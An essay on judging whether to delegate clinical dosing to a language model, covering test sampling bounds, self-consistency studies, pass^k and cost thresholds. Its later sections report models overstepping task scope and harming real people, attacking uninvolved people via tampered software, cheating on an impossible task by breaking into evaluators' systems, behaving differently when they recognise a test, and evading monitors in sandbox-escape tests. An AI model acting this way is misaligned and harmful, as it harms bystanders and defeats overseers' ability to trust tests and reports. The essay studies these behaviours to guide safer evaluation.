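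The four models tested had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. When they simply continued the walk, they reliably named a valid next word. When the walk was in a user's message and the models had to name the next word in their reply, they did much worse, although their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

In another task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models were right more than 75% of the time, so the difficulty can't have been only in working out the rule. Lepori and colleagues call information that a model encodes but doesn't use "inert". The strongest reasoning models could use the grid, but not reliably.

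In the drug example, a probe might correctly read a patient's clearance from a model's activations while the model still recommends the textbook dose. The probe's success would then be no reason to change a judgment based on the model's answers.

### When to change a verdict

Internal evidence of a shortcut that would fail elsewhere in the scope should lower our opinion of a model that has passed a test. Suppose an intervention shows that a model sets the dose by whether the notes contain the word "dialysis", and all the test patients with failing kidneys happened to be on dialysis. The tester should then write notes for patients with failing kidneys who aren't on dialysis. If the model gives them 200 mg, she can reject it on those answers alone.

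Finding the correct rule inside a model that has failed should raise our opinion of the model if something other than a missing rule caused the failure, as with the random-walk taxi. This is the distinction between competence and performance, and the rule is direct evidence of competence. But finding it doesn't make the model more reliable. If a model gives ridiculous answers to 5 questions in a random sample of 1,000, finding the correct rule inside it doesn't change the estimate of how often it will give such answers in future.

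In either case, the tester needs an intervention that changes the answers as predicted on the kind of question she cares about. Such evidence usually covers only a few tasks. The Othello and addition models each did one task in a small, closed domain, and researchers have traced circuits in large commercial models mostly for particular prompts.

Those traces are also a sample, so the formula that applies to answers applies to them too. If researchers traced 50 randomly chosen dosing questions and found that the model used the rule every time, they could be 95% confident only that it uses something else on no more than 5.8% of dosing questions. Most clinics couldn't run these traces themselves, because companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers see its activations.

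## Deciding what to delegate on this evidence

Suppose a clinic sets 50,000 doses of the drug a year and wants a model to take over this work from its pharmacists. The manager has results from every kind of test described so far, but the same score could justify delegation in one clinic and rule it out in another, so she also has to consider which work the model would do, how much harm its worst mistake could cause, and whether anyone would catch that mistake in time.

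### Which work the model would do

"Setting doses" could mean calculating a dose from a clearance figure. It could also mean reading a patient's notes, finding the latest clearance, noticing a second medicine and entering the dose in the record. The longer job can go wrong in many more ways, so good results on the shorter one are little evidence that a model can do the longer one. The manager also needs to know how often each kind of patient comes up, so she can test the rare but dangerous cases separately.

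Many people decide less formally, by trying a model and then trusting it with whatever seems similar to the questions it got right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* examined this habit using 18,972 human judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then gave a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when it would, and the model predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

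These expectations can be badly wrong. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track players swapping positions in a football match became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. Others saw it work out an economic quantity and became more confident that it would solve a simple arithmetic problem, which it also got wrong.

The paper also explains how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but she sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and assumes it can do the easier kind too. She then gives the first model 100 arithmetic problems, which it gets all right, and the second 100 problems of each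 of the three kinds. The second gets only 200 of its 300 right, although it can do everything the first can. The clinic's manager can avoid this mistake by defining the work and then sampling questions from all of it.

### What the worst error would cost

If a correct answer gains one unit and a wrong answer loses α units, delegating a question that the model has a chance p of getting right is worthwhile when

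p − α(1 − p) ≥ 0

p ≥ α / (1 + α)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, α is 1 and the model needs to be right at least half the time. If an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model needs to be right at least 99% of the time.

The same study used these thresholds to compare eight models, scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's actual answers. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best (0.569). At the 99% threshold, where overconfidence lowers the score most, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca scored best (0.392). The researchers conclude that strong models can give people false confidence. That is plausible, but a gap of 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs of questions is small, and the expectations came from the program that predicts people's judgements, not from people who had used these eight models. Developers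 have also long since replaced all eight.

For the clinic, suppose that each dose the model sets saves $5 of a pharmacist's time, and that a severe overdose costs $50,000 in treatment and harm to the patient. The cost ratio α is then 10,000, so delegating is worthwhile only if the model makes a severe error on no more than about one dose in 10,000. Over a year of 50,000 doses, the model would save $250,000, which is enough to pay for five severe errors.

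Pharmacists make severe errors too, so the manager should count only the errors the model would add. If the pharmacists already make three a year, a model that makes eight adds five. She may also decide that no saving justifies some kinds of harm. She can then set the limit directly, without assigning a dollar value to an overdose.

### Whether something else can check the output

The manager tests the model on 1,000 questions drawn from the clinic's work and finds no severe errors. The sampling bound still allows a severe error on up to 0.3% of doses, or 150 a year. If an independent check catches 90% of these before the patient takes the drug, 15 a year could still get through. Both numbers are well above the five a year she can accept.

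| Share of severe errors that the check catches | Severe errors a year still possible after 1,000 clean test questions | Clean test questions needed to bring this down to five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 75 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 15 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 300 |

A good check can therefore replace a lot of testing, but it also costs money. At $1 a dose, it would reduce the savings to $200,000, enough to cover only four severe errors. The manager would then need about 3,750 clean questions with a 90% check.

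The error figures are upper limits at 95% confidence, and the true number could be zero. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would estimate the rate after 1,000 error-free answers at 1 in 1,002, or about 50 severe errors a year before the check.

All these numbers hold only if the test has the same mix of patients as the clinic's real work, equally untidy notes, and the same model version and prompt. If the model made severe errors five times as often in real use, the limits for 1,000 clean questions would be 750 severe errors a year without the check and 75 with it.

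The manager also needs evidence that the check catches 90% of severe errors. She could plant 100 wrong doses in the pharmacists' queue and count how many they notice. If they notice 90, they could still be missing about 16% of such errors, which would let through 25 a year instead of 15. The planted errors should also resemble the model's own. Suppose half of the model's severe errors come from an out-of-date clearance in the record. A pharmacist who checks the dose against the same record will miss all of those. Even if she catches 90% of the rest, the check catches only 45% of severe errors, and as many as 83 a year could get through.

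Mathematics has much stronger checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for people to check a proof repeatedly by hand.

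*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded many of these checks as they ran. His log, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

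People could rely on this proof without first establishing that Claude understands number theory, because a proof found by luck would be just as good. But even a flawless proof would be useless here if people had stated a slightly different theorem for the computer to check, so the first and third grounds matter as much as the last.

A program that multiplies clearance by 2 can check the arithmetic of every dose the model recommends, but not whether the clearance value belongs to this patient. The clinic needs the model to find the right information in the notes, and checking that it has done so takes more work.

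### When a model checks itself

The easiest check is to ask the same model to review its own answer. Many automated systems rely on this, such as a coding program that writes a change and then looks for faults in it. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how consistent the two steps are, which they call generator-evaluator self-consistency. As in the potemkin study's self-checks, a model produces something with a given property and then judges it in a separate query.

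The researchers used 12 tests of three kinds. The first kind involves altering a multiple-choice question. For example, the model rewrites a question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer it. In the second, the model explains an answer, sometimes in a deliberately faulty way, and then judges the explanation. The third covers examples and properties of a concept. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took the tests on questions from five benchmarks. The tests covered 491 concepts and produced 3,951 results. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions that a model had originally answered incorrectly.

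Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.89 when the models judged their own valid examples and 0.58 when they had given a correct answer with a wrong explanation. In the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the option it had just made correct 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 30% of the time, though the margins of error are wide.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether the more consistent models were safer. They used a collection of 215 mistakes by medical chatbots that clinicians had confirmed as real errors. In one case, a patient reports high blood sugar and having fainted at work, but the chatbot doesn't ask enough about the fainting or explain how to monitor blood sugar at home. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of the known mistakes that the model repeated. They then fitted the equation

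log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × accuracy on medical exam questions + β₂ × self-consistency

Models that did better on the exam questions repeated fewer mistakes. But β₂ was 1.116, so the more self-consistent models repeated more. If one model's self-consistency is 0.2 higher than another's (about one standard deviation in these data), its odds of repeating a mistake are e^(1.116 × 0.2) = 1.25 times as high. If the less consistent model repeats 30% of the mistakes, we would expect the other to repeat about 35%.

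The estimate is imprecise. When the researchers allowed for correlation within each concept and within each model (two-way clustering), the p-value was 0.036 and the 95% interval ran from about 1% higher odds to 54% higher odds. The estimate also depends on very few models. The researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the medical analysis, which apparently left nine, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small.

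The link also disappeared when the researchers compared each model only with itself, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). So a clinic can't use a model's consistency on different topics to predict where the model will repeat these mistakes.

Much of the result comes from one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then classifies that reasoning as complete or incomplete. Without this test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig compare the test to a common mistake in triage, where a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out the safety warnings. This comparison doesn't explain the result well, because a model counts as consistent on the test when it identifies its reasoning as incomplete, and we would expect such a model to leave out fewer warnings, not more.

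The study is also observational, so some other difference between the models could explain both measurements. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model with that tendency might approve its own work and also reassure patients too readily.

So the study is weak evidence that consistency itself makes a model more dangerous. It is still a good reason not to choose a model because its answers are consistent, and not to treat a model's review of its own doses as an independent check, since the 3 mg model would approve all of its own.

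### Whether it works every time

An agent, a model that works with software tools, may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers often run each task several times. They may report the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in k attempts, usually written pass@k, or the share it completes every time, written pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is only about 43% (0.9^8). Someone who wants one good idea may care about pass@k, but a clinic that gives the agent the same job every day needs pass^k.

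If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, a tester can estimate pass^k by calculating the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 126/252, or 50%.

How failures are spread across tasks also matters for delegation. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. If the second agent's failures are all on patients who take several medicines, the clinic can keep those patients for the pharmacists and delegate the rest. The first agent's failures are harder to predict, but running it twice will often expose them because the two answers will differ. This check doesn't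 work for the second agent, because it fails on the same tasks every time.

Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of a test's results matched its most common result. The models' judgements of their own work were therefore fairly stable, so asking for the same review again would seldom change the verdict.

A tester who repeats a task only a few times can easily miss rare but serious behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the evaluation five times would have a 31% chance of seeing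 no such actions.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

For the kinds of case it has sampled, the clinic needs only reliability. Understanding matters for the cases that nobody thought to include.

Suppose the laboratory starts reporting clearance in litres per hour. A healthy 25-year-old runner whose result used to be 100 now gets a 6, and a model that applies the rule to this number recommends 12 mg instead of 200 mg. A pharmacist who understood the drug would wonder how the runner's kidneys could barely work, and she would ask the laboratory. Test questions that all used the old unit wouldn't have revealed the problem.

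Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that if the manager draws her test cases at random from last year's patients, unusual cases will appear about as often as they did in the clinic. She can also add a simple safeguard. For example, sending every patient with a clearance below 20 to a pharmacist would have caught the change of unit.

This reply works for surprises that have happened before and for those that produce strange numbers. It doesn't cover a new version of the tablet that releases the drug more slowly, because the clearance and the dose would both look normal. Nobody can list every change in advance, so the clinic needs some reason, such as evidence of understanding, to expect that the model or the person who checks it would notice an unlisted one.

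The what-if questions, changed rules and new combinations described earlier are useful here because they test the model outside its routine work. A model that can explain why the dose depends on clearance, and work out what a damaged liver would change, is more likely to handle the slow-release tablet correctly. But the results are weaker evidence about changes the tester didn't think of.

She should also include questions that the model can't answer, such as one about a patient whose notes give two conflicting clearance values. The right response is to refer the patient to a pharmacist. A model that does this reliably is safer with unforeseen cases than one that always gives a dose, even if the second model gets more of the ordinary doses right.

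### When a model recognises the test

The calculation for the clinic assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use, but a model that can tell the two apart might not. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网.

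The essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates a model's ability to recognise a test from whether its behaviour changes when it does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety tests, and in 43% of the transcripts its scoring linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

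*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one such estimate from a small experiment. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without a sentence at the start of the prompt that identifies the task as part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it 57% of the time without the sentence and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one unusual task, but a fivefold difference between test and use would turn the clinic's 150 possible errors into 750.

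These results concern shortcuts, and a model has less obvious reason to calculate a dose differently when it suspects a test. Still, the manager can easily repeat the experiment by giving the model the same patients with and without a sentence that says this is a test, and comparing the doses. If the doses are the same, she has some evidence that recognising a test doesn't affect how the model does this work, though it may suspect a test in both cases. A better method is to test the model on real patients as they arrive, because then she is checking the work itself.

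### Knowing what is wanted and doing it

A model can understand a task and still not do what its user wants. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to study what lay behind it, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were only part of the simulation. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

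Asking more questions about what would harm people wouldn't have exposed this, because the model could answer them. A dosing agent could likewise know every rule about the drug and still mark difficult patients as finished without setting a dose when told to clear the day's queue. To look for this, a tester has to give the agent a job it can't finish honestly and record what it does. AISI once did so by accident, when a set-up error made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

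This also affects how much the clinic can expect from a check. A pharmacist who catches 90% of honest mistakes may catch far fewer errors that an agent has covered up. In another of AISI's tests, researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a second program monitored them. In the least protected environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, and AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards. The test therefore shows what the model can do when told to, not how often it would try in a clinic.

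The clinic can reduce this risk by letting the agent only propose doses, not enter them or close patients' files. The agent then has few ways to hide a problem.

### Dividing the work and trying it out

The manager can decide separately for each part of the job whether to use the model, because the parts differ in what could go wrong and in how easily someone else could catch it.

| Part of the work | Worst likely error | Available check | Reasonable choice |
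|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying clearance by 2 | A wrong dose | Recalculation | Use an ordinary program, not the model |
| Finding the clearance and other medicines in the notes | A figure from the wrong patient | Comparison with the laboratory's own records | Delegate to the model, with the check |
| Drafting an explanation for the patient | Misleading advice | A pharmacist reads it before it goes out | Delegate the draft |
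| Dosing patients with failing kidneys who take several medicines | A fatal overdose | A pharmacist works out the dose again | Leave it with the pharmacists |

In the last row, the check takes as long as the work, so delegating would save no time. That could change if the model passed a large separate test on these patients, or if someone found a faster check.

Before relying on the model for the parts she wants to delegate, the manager can run a trial. For three months, the pharmacists set every dose as usual without seeing the model's recommendations, and afterwards she compares their doses with the model's. The clinic gives up $62,500 in savings but gets 12,500 real cases, including their notes and any surprises that turn up. If the model makes no severe errors in them, the upper limit on severe errors falls to 12 a year. A check that catches 90% of them would reduce that to about one,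 which is below the four the clinic can accept.

The result applies only to the version of the model tested, so another trial is needed after an update. The pharmacists could also keep setting a random 5% of doses themselves, about 2,500 a year, for comparison. If the model's rate of severe errors rose to one in 1,000, they would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one severe error within the year.
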